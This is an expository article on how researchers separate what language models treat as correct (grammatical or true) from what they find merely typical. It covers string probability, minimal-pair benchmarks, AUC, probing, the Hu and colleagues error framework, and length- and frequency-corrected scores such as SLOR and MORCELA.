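# Separating what language models judge correct from what they find typical

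## What correct and typical mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. This training targets only what people write, but many uses of language models depend on whether a sentence is good English or whether a statement is true. A sentence can be common but wrong, or correct but so odd that nobody has ever written it.

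Text is *correct* if it meets a standard, which is the rules of the language for a sentence and the facts for a statement. Its *typicality* is how common, expected or fluent it is, whether or not it is correct. A model's output mixes the two, and researchers in linguistics and machine learning have developed several ways to tell them apart.

### Probabilities of tokens and strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, a lecture to linguists, uses the example "Colorless green ideas". The next token might be "sleep" with probability 0.3, "are" with 0.2, or "live" with 0.1, and other tokens have lower probabilities, down to almost zero.

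The probability of a whole string follows by the chain rule. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and carry on to the end:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

This product is the *string probability*, and it shrinks fast as the string gets longer. Futrell reports that GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns one five-word sentence a probability of about 2^-90. That number has 27 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

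If a model gives the four tokens of "The keys are rusty" the probabilities 1/4, 1/256, 1/4 and 1/16, the string's probability is 1/65,536, or 2^-16, and its base-2 logarithm is -16. *Perplexity*, which is higher for more unexpected text, adjusts for length. It is the base of the logarithm raised to the average negative log probability per token. Here that average is 16/4 = 4, so the perplexity is 2^4 = 16. This means that the average uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among sixteen equally likely tokens.

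Much of the work on grammar uses *base models*, which are trained only to predict the next token. Developers further tune assistants such as ChatGPT to follow instructions. These instruction-tuned models still produce token probabilities, but these reflect suitable replies more than text in general. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses only base models because tuning shifts next-token probabilities in ways that depend on the task. Futrell also prefers models small enough to run on a laptop, though figures from such small models do not necessarily hold for the much larger commercial ones.

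### A rare correct sentence and a common error

*Grammaticality* is whether a sentence follows the rules of a language. Noam Chomsky made the classic case for separating it from typicality in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He argued that neither string had appeared in English before, so a statistical model would rule out both, yet any speaker can tell that only the first is a sentence. He wrote that ranking all strings of a given length by how closely they statistically approximate English would leave "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat this claim as a testable prediction about modern models.

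The famous pair is weaker evidence than it seems. The linguist Jon Sprouse and colleagues point out that the reversed string is about 38 times less probable than the original when probabilities are estimated from three-word sequences, so even a crude statistical model separates the two. The original sentence is also no longer rare, after more than sixty years of quotation. Futrell uses new words in the same pattern, and GPT-2 still assigns the grammatical order a higher probability. "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" gets about 2^-90 and its reversal about 2^-93, a factor of eight.

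Another of Futrell's pairs illustrates Chomsky's point better. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^-49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^-55. Both have four words, but the ungrammatical one is about 64 times as probable, presumably because "snails" and "died" are much more common than "crustaceans" and "expired".

Some errors are ordinary. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" comes right before it, and people slip into "are". Wang and colleagues take this sentence from earlier work and compare it with a longer one about a key "so thoroughly rusted" that nobody could get it into the keyhole. The longer sentence is grammatical, but it expresses a complicated and unusual thought. They judge that the faulty sentence is almost certainly more likely in real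 use, though they did not count occurrences.

The rule has a visible effect on probability when everything else stays fixed. Futrell compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty". These form a *minimal pair*, two sentences with nearly the same meaning that differ in one respect, which makes one grammatical and the other not. GPT-2 gives the grammatical one about 3.25 times the probability of the other. Word choice can change the probability by a factor of 64, which easily hides a factor of three.

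### From grammaticality to common belief

*Acceptability* is how good a sentence seems to someone judging it, which linguists measure by asking people to rate sentences. It depends on a sentence's plausibility, length and familiarity as well as its grammaticality, which is whether it follows the rules of the language. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" breaks no rule of English, but nearly everyone rejects it.

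*Plausibility* is how likely the described event or state is in the world, whereas acceptability is a rating of the sentence itself. One test set that Wang and colleagues use pairs "The actor won the award" with "The actor won the battle". Both are sound English, but the second describes a less likely event.

*Truth* is agreement with the facts. Plausible statements are often false, and some implausible ones are true. For example, Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the Sun once.

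A *commonly held belief* is a claim that many people think is true, whether or not it is. For generations, people have repeated the false claim that humans use only ten percent of their brains.

Grammaticality and truth are standards of correctness. The popularity of a belief bears on typicality, and so does plausibility, since people write more about likely events than about unlikely ones. Acceptability is harder to classify because human ratings of it already mix correctness and typicality.

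Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested distinctions of this kind by measuring *surprisal*, the negative log probability, for four departures from a normal sentence. The mildest was an infrequent combination of words at the end of the sentence. Next came an adjective and noun that fit together oddly given how the world is, then a verb with an impossible object (nobody can drink a laptop), and last a reversal of word order that breaks the grammar. If string probability followed the seriousness of the violation, surprisal should rise in that order. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*.

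Researchers can also ask people about typicality directly. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed 100 native English speakers two sentences at a time and asked which one they would be "more likely to encounter in the world", in speech or writing. A person could sensibly pick the cabinets error over the rusted key, but should pick the rusted key if asked which sentence is good English.

### Why correct text tends to be probable

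Most published text is grammatical, and much of it is true. A model that closely matches such text will therefore generally give correct strings high probabilities, even if nothing inside it corresponds to correctness itself. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, describe this as the main objection to using probability as evidence of grammatical knowledge. Ungrammatical sentences are also unlikely, so a model could favour the grammatical string for either reason. The linguist Roni Katzir went further in 2023, calling the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models.

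The same training text contains slips and misconceptions, and a good predictor has to allow for them. A model that gave the cabinets error no probability at all would be a worse model of English as people use it. Hu and colleagues remark that it would also be less useful, because people will type ungrammatical things into it in any realistic application. Li and Kim note from earlier studies that word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and knowledge of the world also affect string probability. A low probability could come from any of these.

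Ordinary text cannot settle which property a measure follows, since correct and common mostly occur together there. A *crossed design* can. It is a test set with all four combinations of correct or incorrect and common or rare, as here with one sentence for grammar and one for facts in each cell:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | "The keys are on the table." / "Paris is the capital of France." | "The key to the cabinets are on the table." / "Humans use only ten percent of their brains." |
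| **Rare** | "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." / "Astronomers discovered Neptune before Paris had the Eiffel Tower." | "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." / "A baker in Lisbon discovered Neptune." |

Chomsky's sentence belongs in the rare row only as of 1957, and the cabinets sentence is common as a type of error more than as an exact string. The most useful comparison is between the common errors and the rare correct sentences, because typicality and correctness rank them differently. A measure of pure typicality ranks the misconception above the fact about Neptune, while a measure of correctness ranks the fact higher. Both measures rank "Paris is the capital of France" above the sentence about the Lisbon baker, so that comparison can't distinguish them.

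### Scoring a measure with AUC

Any such measure gives each item a score, and researchers usually summarize how well it works with *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is calculated as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect item in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

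Futrell's figures show how the AUC is calculated. The grammatical strings have log probabilities of -90 (the flavorless thoughts) and -55 (the crustaceans), and the ungrammatical ones have -93 (the reversed thoughts) and -49 (the snails). Both grammatical strings score higher than the reversed thoughts and lower than the snails, so the grammatical string scores higher in two of the four pairings and the AUC is 0.5. The same calculation works for a hundred thousand strings, though four hand-picked ones can't be used to estimate GPT-2's ability.

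AUC is more practical than accuracy because accuracy requires a cut-off, and it is hard to choose the string probability below which a sentence should count as ungrammatical. Accuracy can also make a poor classifier look good. In CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences with acceptability labels, 70.4 percent are labeled acceptable, so a program that approved every sentence would be about 70 percent accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

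But how informative AUC is depends on the test set. A measure that scores every common item 1 and every rare item 0, regardless of correctness, has an AUC of 1 if all the correct items are common and all the incorrect ones are rare. Its AUC is 0.5 if the set has equal numbers of common correct, common incorrect, rare correct and rare incorrect items, and 0 if all the correct items are rare and all the incorrect ones are common.

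### Three readings of a model

Researchers can look for a model's distinction between correct and incorrect sentences in three places. The most direct is the string probability, whose logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens.

Researchers can also ask the model for a verbal verdict. They put the sentence inside a *judgement prompt* such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" and note whether the model gives more probability to "Yes" or to "No". If a company keeps the model's probabilities and internals private, they can use the reply alone. But answering requires more than a grasp of grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would grasp sentence structure just as well but couldn't answer the question. Futrell objects that asking tests only the ability to talk about language. Some models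 also have a *yes-bias*, a tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the sentence.

The remaining place to look is inside the model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. Wang and colleagues took the activations at a sentence's last token and trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the sentence is grammatical. This requires access to the model's internals and labeled sentences to train the probe on.

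All three readings also apply to facts if we replace the sentence with a statement and "grammatical" with "true". We infer what a model "treats as correct" from its behaviour or activations, and each reading supports that inference only under certain assumptions. Comparing probabilities assumes that other influences on probability cancel out, asking the model assumes that it can handle the question, and probing assumes that the probe has found correctness and not something that merely accompanies it.

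The readings can also disagree about the same model. Across six base models and three English test sets, Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between string probabilities and probe scores of only 0.09 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They applied all three readings to the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs. When they pooled the sentences instead of comparing them within pairs, string probability reached an AUC of 0.61 and the probe about 0.74. The yes-or-no verdicts were near chance, perhaps because such a small model learns little from the worked examples in a prompt. A researcher who used only the prompt would have concluded that this model cannot distinguish good sentences from bad ones.

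## How grammar and meaning both enter the probability of a sentence

Researchers have tested the grammar of language models with minimal pairs for years, usually explaining only briefly and informally why comparing two probabilities should show anything about grammatical rules. Hu and colleagues give a full explanation, starting with how people produce the text that models learn from. A writer has something to say and puts it into words, mostly following the rules of the language but sometimes making mistakes. The probabilities of an accurate model therefore depend on both what people tend to say and how correctly they say it.

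### Messages and their realizations

Call what the writer wants to convey the *message*, m. Let G equal 1 if the writer puts it into words according to the rules of the language, and 0 if something goes wrong. The probability of a string s is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\;\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

P(m) is how likely people are to express the message m. P(g | m) is the chance that they express it correctly (g = 1) or incorrectly (g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is the chance that the result is the string s. The same string can be produced in several ways, so the formula adds up their probabilities. "The moon emerges" is nearly always a grammatical sentence about one moon, but it might occasionally come from someone who meant to write "The moons emerge".

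To keep the sum manageable, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct realization and that each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. In real language, different sentences can describe the same event, as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" do. The framework treats these as two messages. A "message" is therefore a meaning together with a choice of phrasing, and an unusual but correct construction counts as an unlikely message, not an error.

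A string is grammatical if it correctly expresses some message. An ungrammatical string can still have a most likely message, usually that of the closest grammatical string. Readers rely on this whenever they understand a sentence with a mistake in it.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with eight strings made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five, such as "A moon emerge", are not. People on Earth should be most likely to write about the moon, less likely to write about an unspecified moon, and least likely to write about several moons.

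GPT-2's probabilities reflect both grammar and message. The three grammatical strings are more probable on average than the five ungrammatical ones, but strings with the singular "moon" tend to be more probable than strings with "moons". As a result, GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

### What an error costs

The framework also needs a model of how people make mistakes. Hu and colleagues assume that an incorrect realization usually stays close to the correct one. Each error has a small probability ε, so the chance of exactly d errors is about (1 − ε)ε^d. If ε is 0.02, for example, about 98 percent of sentences have no error, 2 percent have one and 0.04 percent have two.

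A writer can also make many different errors, and a particular faulty string results from only one of them. If K errors are possible at each step, one specific error multiplies the string's probability by about ε/K. With an ε of 0.02 and 20 possible errors, that factor is 0.02/20, or 10^-3. For two specific errors, it is 10^-6.

This is enough to work out the probability of any string. A grammatical string gets most of its probability from its own message, which writers realize correctly with probability 1 − ε, or nearly 1. Other people's slips add a little. An ungrammatical string has no correct route, so all of its probability comes from slips, mostly from messages that are only one error away. Suppose s and s′ are the grammatical and ungrammatical members of a minimal pair with the message m, and no other message is that close. Then

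$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Both lines contain the log probability of the message, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves only the penalty for the error. The full derivation has another term for any other messages near the faulty string, and Hu and colleagues treat that term as constant across pairs.

The approximations hold only if errors are rare and about equally rare whatever the message. As an exception to the second condition, Hu and colleagues mention that people are probably more likely to make a mistake when the correct sentence has several clauses nested inside one another.

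The string also can't be too close to the string for a much more probable message. "The office has a causal dress code" is grammatical but very odd. Suppose its intended message has a probability of 10^-10, and the same message with "casual" has a probability of 10^-6. If swapping the two letters by mistake has a probability of 10^-3, misspellings of "casual" add 10^-9 to the probability of the odd sentence. That is ten times the contribution from people who mean "causal", so the string's probability would mostly reflect typing errors.

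For the same reason, messages further away must not be so probable that they offset the distance. Hu and colleagues consider these assumptions generally plausible and suggest that cases where they fail could also be informative.

### Why a pair works and a threshold fails

Now take two messages, a common one with a probability of 10^-6 and a rare one with a probability of 10^-10, and an error that costs a factor of 10^-3:

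| | Correct sentence | Same sentence with the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Common message** | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| **Rare message** | 10^-10 | 10^-13 |

Each correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version, but the faulty common sentence is ten times as probable as the correct rare one. No probability cut-off can therefore separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones, because any cut-off low enough to accept the correct rare sentence also accepts the faulty common one.

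The messages differ in probability by a factor of 10,000, but the error lowers a string's probability by a factor of only 1,000. In general, a grammatical string is more probable than an ungrammatical string with a different message unless its own message is rarer by a larger factor than the error's effect. Real errors can have a much smaller effect than the one in this example. GPT-2's probabilities for the sentences about rusty keys differed by a factor of only about three.

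Hu and colleagues expect a better model to give less probability to errors and more similar probabilities to plausible messages, which should reduce the overlap somewhat. But there is a mathematical limit to this improvement. The probabilities of all strings sum to 1, so at most a billion strings can have a probability of 10^-9 or more. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones. Any cut-off above zero therefore rejects nearly all of them, and any ungrammatical string with a nonzero probability is more probable than infinitely many grammatical strings.

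This can seem to conflict with the fact that language models almost always write grammatically. Hu and colleagues call the contrast counterintuitive and relate it to other cases where models can generate things that they are bad at judging. Their own error model partly explains it. How often a model writes ungrammatically depends on the total probability of all ungrammatical strings. If ε is 0.02, that total is about 2 percent, so about 98 percent of the sentences sampled from these probabilities would be grammatical. Some ungrammatical strings would still be more probable than many rare grammatical ones.

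### How researchers build and score minimal pairs

A minimal-pair benchmark is a large collection of such pairs, usually covering many grammatical phenomena. BLiMP generates its pairs from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words. Templates produce many sentences, but these range from plausible to rather strange. SyntaxGym uses hand-built items and avoids implausible sentences. SCaMP, from McCoy and Griffiths, has a plausible part and an implausible part of 67,000 pairs each.

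A researcher counts a pair as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher string probability, which can be measured without a prompt. The model's score is the share of correct pairs, so guessing gives 50 percent.

Implausible sentences do no harm here as long as both members of a pair express the same message. A strange message lowers both probabilities equally. A mismatch between the messages is the real danger, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with these two sentences:

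- "Cordelia went to the store herself."
- "He went to the store herself."

The sentence about Cordelia is grammatical, but people write about "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A model that gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability may still have learned the rule for "herself". If sentences about Cordelia are 10,000 times rarer and the wrong pronoun makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, even a perfect predictor will give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. A fairer test compares "He went to the store himself" with "He went to the store herself", although a reader of the second sentence can't be sure whether the writer meant a man or a woman.

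Hu and colleagues warn that loosely matched pairs can make models look worse at grammar than they are. Such pairs can also make models look better. If the grammatical sentence has the more common message, a model with no sense of the rule will still get the pair right. A benchmark with mismatches in both directions could have an unremarkable average score that is a poor measure of grammatical ability.

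Two sentences can differ by one edit without expressing the same message. Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair as a grammatical string and a faulty version exactly one error away, where the faulty version most likely comes from the same message. They count seven such pairs among the eight moon strings, which is right only if "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" are a pair. These differ by one edit, but a reader of "The moon emerge" will probably assume the writer meant "The moon emerges", so the pair doesn't meet the requirement about the message. It is also the pair in which GPT-2 gives the faulty string the higher probability.

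### Testing the predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from the framework and test them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English, they use GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta. For Chinese, they use two comparable models. All four are base models from 2019 to 2024, but the predictions should hold for any model whose probabilities match ordinary text reasonably well.

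The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together. The framework implies that an ungrammatical sentence about something common is more probable than an ungrammatical sentence about something rare. If only grammaticality mattered, both would have a probability near zero. The correlation should also be weaker when the two sentences in a pair differ more in meaning.

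Nobody can observe a message directly, so Hu and colleagues used sentence embeddings to estimate how much the messages of two paired sentences differed. These embeddings are lists of numbers from a separate model, which gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the distance between the two embeddings. The log probabilities of the paired sentences were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

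This correlation rules out the idea that models treat all ungrammatical strings as equally impossible. Otherwise the test is not very demanding, because two sentences that share nearly all of their words would have correlated probabilities even in a model that only counted how often each word occurs. Such a model has no information about grammar beyond individual words, so the correlation alone can't show that a language model has any.

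The second prediction involves people. Hu and colleagues assume that a person's acceptability rating depends on how plausible the message is and how badly the sentence is formed:

$$\text{Acc}(s) \approx W_1 \log P(m) + W_2\, d \log \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

The weights W₁ and W₂ are how much each of these matters to the rater, and d is the number of errors. The message term cancels when we subtract the ratings of two sentences with the same message, just as it does for the model's log probabilities. Only the penalty for the error remains in both cases, so an error that greatly lowers a sentence's probability should also greatly lower its rating. This only works if the penalty varies between errors. If every pair contained one error with the same ε and K, all the differences would be equal and there would be no variation to correlate.

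The English ratings came from 1,883 pairs based on examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ones from 213 pairs based on a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated every sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Some of the original pairs contained sentences that had little in common. One combined a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed the quarter of pairs that needed the most edits to turn one sentence into the other.

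In both languages, larger differences in log probability accompanied larger differences in human ratings. Hu and colleagues cite similar results from a Dutch collection. This is better evidence than the first prediction offers, because people's ratings come from outside the model and the messages largely cancel out.

The framework also implies that this agreement should weaken as the sentences in a pair become less similar in meaning. It did in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of distances, that Chinese speakers might weigh other things in their ratings, or that the Chinese embedding model was less accurate. The Chinese set is also small. Ten groups would have only about 16 pairs each after the filter, and correlations from so few pairs are very noisy. The Chinese result is therefore more a failure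 to confirm this part of the prediction than evidence against it.

The last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical and ungrammatical strings poorly when they are not compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues found this even after adjusting the probabilities for sentence length and word frequency. But when they compared the sentences within each pair, the same English models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 percent of the time.

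The models still got about one pair in five wrong. Some of those failures may come from poorly matched pairs and others from rules the models never learned, and we can't tell from the overall score how many there are of each. A researcher could explain away any failure by blaming the pair, so they would have to check how well the pair matches in meaning before looking at the model's answer.

### Likelihood as a substitute for grammaticality

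Katzir thinks language models can't distinguish likely sentences from grammatical ones because all their judgements come from likelihood. This objection is more basic than any dispute over test sentences. To illustrate it, he asked ChatGPT which word better continues "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", "are" or "destroys". ChatGPT chose "are", although the subject, "duck", is singular.

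This is a poor test by the standards of Hu and colleagues, because "are" is much more common than "destroys" and the two words lead to very different messages. Comparing "is" with "are" would isolate the agreement rule. The example also relies on a prompted answer, which brings in other difficulties. But Katzir could fairly reply that an English speaker has no trouble with the original question and doesn't need the words to be equally common. He also expected that later models would do better on such examples and that this would not change his argument.

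Fox and Katzir argued in 2024 that the best theories of human language distinguish correctness from likelihood, and knowledge of a language from the mistakes people make when using it. According to Hu and colleagues, Fox and Katzir also accept that probability and grammaticality sometimes correspond closely enough for probability to be informative. Their position is compatible with using minimal pairs, because they mainly reject language models as theories of the human mind, and a model can be a bad theory of the mind even if its probabilities contain information about English grammar.

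Evelina Leivada and colleagues criticized the method more directly in 2024. People can judge a sentence on its own, so if a model needs a comparison sentence, they wrote, "this already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They also argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They tested 13 open models on two test sets, and even the best possible cut-off classified only 55 to 61 percent of sentences correctly.

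Hu and colleagues reply that we should expect this from a good predictor of text. A string's probability depends partly on how likely its message is, so if a probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly, that isn't evidence that the model lacks grammatical knowledge. They add that a fair test has to suit what is being tested.

The reply shows that failing to find a cut-off doesn't prove that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. But we still can't tell from the probability of a single new sentence whether it is grammatical, which is the ability Leivada and colleagues found missing. To remove the effect of the message, we would need to know its probability, P(m), from some other source, but in this framework the probability of a grammatical sentence is practically the same as P(m).

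Comparing the sentence with all its close neighbours wouldn't solve this either. "The moon emerge" would look suspicious next to the more probable "The moon emerges", but so would "The moons emerge", which is grammatical.

### Possible and impossible language

Leivada's group later tested whether ungrammatical strings have a distinctive level of surprisal. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* covers eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and uses 50 sentences for each of four departures from a normal sentence. For example, the variants of "John was craving a glass of cold water" end in "cold beer", "cold tears", "cold laptops" and the ungrammatical "water cold".

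Endings like "cold beer" made no significant difference to surprisal. All three kinds of violation raised it considerably in every model, so the models did respond to broken word order. But endings like "cold tears" were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more surprising in the eighth, and endings like "cold laptops" were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in all eight.

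The researchers compare using probability to judge grammaticality with using a life satisfaction questionnaire to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder. If we know that one of two people has the disorder, that person will probably report lower satisfaction than the other. But we can't diagnose a stranger from a low score, since people are dissatisfied for many reasons. On this view, minimal pairs seem to measure grammaticality only because their designers have removed every other source of surprise.

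The experiment has limits that its authors acknowledge. Adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish and other Romance languages, and these models were trained on text in many languages, which may have made "water cold" less surprising. Each condition also contains only one type of violation, so a different grammatical error might have produced a larger effect.

Even at face value, the results fit the framework of Hu and colleagues. "Cold laptops" changes the message to one hardly anyone expresses, while "water cold" keeps the message but adds an error. The worked example had the same pattern, with a probability of 10^-10 for the correct but rare sentence and 10^-9 for the faulty but common one. Both groups agree that a low probability alone isn't enough to tell whether a string breaks a rule.

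They disagree about what a controlled comparison can show. The questionnaire analogy is a good objection to using probability to diagnose an unknown sentence. In a minimal pair, though, the researcher already knows which sentence is ungrammatical and is testing the model. If only the grammar changes and the probability falls, the model is sensitive to that change, even if many other changes would also lower the probability. Controlled experiments usually aim to remove other causes, and doing so does not create the result.

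Leivada and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity merely reflects the low probability models assign to patterns absent from their training data. The equations are consistent with this explanation. In the framework, an error lowers a sentence's probability because few people make it, so a minimal pair compares how often people use two forms to express the same message. This controls for how typical the message is, but not for how typical the form is. The comparison still works as a test of grammar because most people usually follow most grammatical rules.

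Comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and a faulty version of it should fail to identify the correct one when most writers make the mistake. Suppose six out of ten writers got a difficult construction wrong in the same way and the other four got it right. The faulty version would then be 1.5 times as probable as the correct one, so a perfect predictor would rank it higher, while human raters who know the rule would still prefer the correct version. This is another reason to include common errors in a test set.

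The equations also don't require the model to contain anything like G. They describe how people produce text, and any system that predicts this text accurately will assign similar probabilities, however it arrives at them. Katzir's claim that models have no distinction between likely and grammatical is partly about what is inside them, so probes of their activations, like those of Wang and colleagues, test it more directly.

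## Adjusting probability for sentence length and word frequency

Besides grammar and message, a sentence's probability also depends on its length and the frequency of its words. Because these last two are easy to measure, researchers have tried to correct for them.

### Long sentences and rare words

Extra tokens lower a sentence's probability even when nothing is wrong with them. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) point out in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* that joining two good sentences with a conjunction often makes another good sentence, but its probability may be little more than the product of the two. If each sentence has a probability of 10^-12, the probability of the combination is around 10^-24.

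Rare words have a similar effect. "I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat", but much less probable.

The simplest correction for length is the *mean log probability*, the log probability divided by the number of tokens. Unlike raw probability, the mean doesn't keep falling as sentences get longer, so infinitely many sentences can score above a given cut-off, as Lau and colleagues note.

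Rare words still lower the mean. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, compare two equally fluent sentences of the same length, one containing "France" and the other "Tuvalu". The first will probably have the higher mean because people write about France more often. Kann et al. argue that a word should lower the score if it is unlikely at its position in the sentence, but not if it is merely rare in general.

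### SLOR and related scores

To correct for rare words, we need each word's *unigram probability*, its overall frequency in a large collection of text. Let L be the sentence's log probability under the model, U the sum of the log unigram probabilities of its words, and N its length. U is what the sentence's log probability would be if each word were drawn independently according to its frequency. Subtracting U from L removes the part of the log probability that comes from word frequency alone.

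*SLOR*, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also divides by length. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed it in 2012 for a different task, and Lau and colleagues applied it to acceptability:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{L - U}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\log P(s) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n)\right)$$

This example uses invented natural-log values for two five-word sentences. Sentence A, "The man saw the house", has L = −20 and U = −32. Sentence B, "The surgeon sutured the laceration", has L = −38 and U = −52. B has rarer words, but they fit together well.

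| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | L | −20 | −38 |
| Mean log probability | L / N | −4 | −7.6 |
| Frequency subtraction | L − U | 12 | 14 |
| Frequency division | −L / U | −0.63 | −0.73 |
| SLOR | (L − U) / N | 2.4 | 2.8 |

A is far more probable, but B has the higher SLOR. The ranking depends on the correction, because dividing by the summed word frequencies puts A first again.

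Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR is also an average of a familiar quantity from information theory. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a word and its context is the logarithm of how much more probable the word is in that context than in general. Since L is a sum over the words, we can subtract the unigram term for each word separately:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})}{p(w_n)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PMI}(w_n;\, w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

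A SLOR of 2.4 means that the words of sentence A are on average about 11 times as probable in context as in general (a geometric mean, because SLOR averages logarithms). For B, the factor is about 16. SLOR therefore measures how well the words fit their contexts, and they can fit badly because of grammar or meaning.

### Early results against human ratings

Lau and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings. To get sentences of varying quality, they machine-translated ordinary sentences into another language and back, which introduced many kinds of errors. Online workers rated the resulting sentences, and the researchers calculated how strongly each score correlated with the average ratings, with 1 being a perfect straight-line relationship.

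Their best model on these sentences was a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and updates an internal summary. They trained each model on only about 100 million words. The table shows the network's correlations, including on a small set of textbook examples. The last column gives a human benchmark, the correlation between one randomly chosen person's rating of each sentence and the average of the others.

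| Test set | Log probability | Mean log probability | Frequency subtraction | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
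| Textbook examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

SLOR beat raw log probability on all five sets of translated sentences, and in German and Russian it came fairly close to the human benchmark. Subtracting word frequencies without dividing by length did much worse. This is probably because most words are more probable in context than in general, so each one adds to the score and long sentences have an advantage.

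The textbook examples came from a book on syntax. Lau and colleagues removed those that experts found odd in meaning, which left 133 sentences whose ratings should mostly reflect grammar. SLOR did worse than raw log probability on these sentences for the neural network, though it did slightly better for some simpler models. The researchers point out that the sentences have fewer than ten words and often a single error, so there is little variation in length to correct for.

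They also tried scoring a sentence by its single least expected word, relative to that word's frequency. On the textbook examples, this score had a correlation of 0.51 with a model that looks only one word back, trained on Wikipedia, but only 0.04 with the neural network. Results that vary this much on 133 sentences are weak evidence for or against any particular score. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also found that SLOR performed poorly with its own models.

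### Fitting the corrections to people's ratings

SLOR subtracts the full word frequencies and divides by the full length for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, saw no reason to assume that one correction suits all models. They developed a score called MORCELA with two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

$$\text{MORCELA}(s) = \frac{L - \beta U + \gamma}{N}$$

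β sets how much of the word frequencies to subtract. γ adjusts for length, since adding a fixed number before dividing by N helps short sentences more than long ones. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the score is the same as SLOR.

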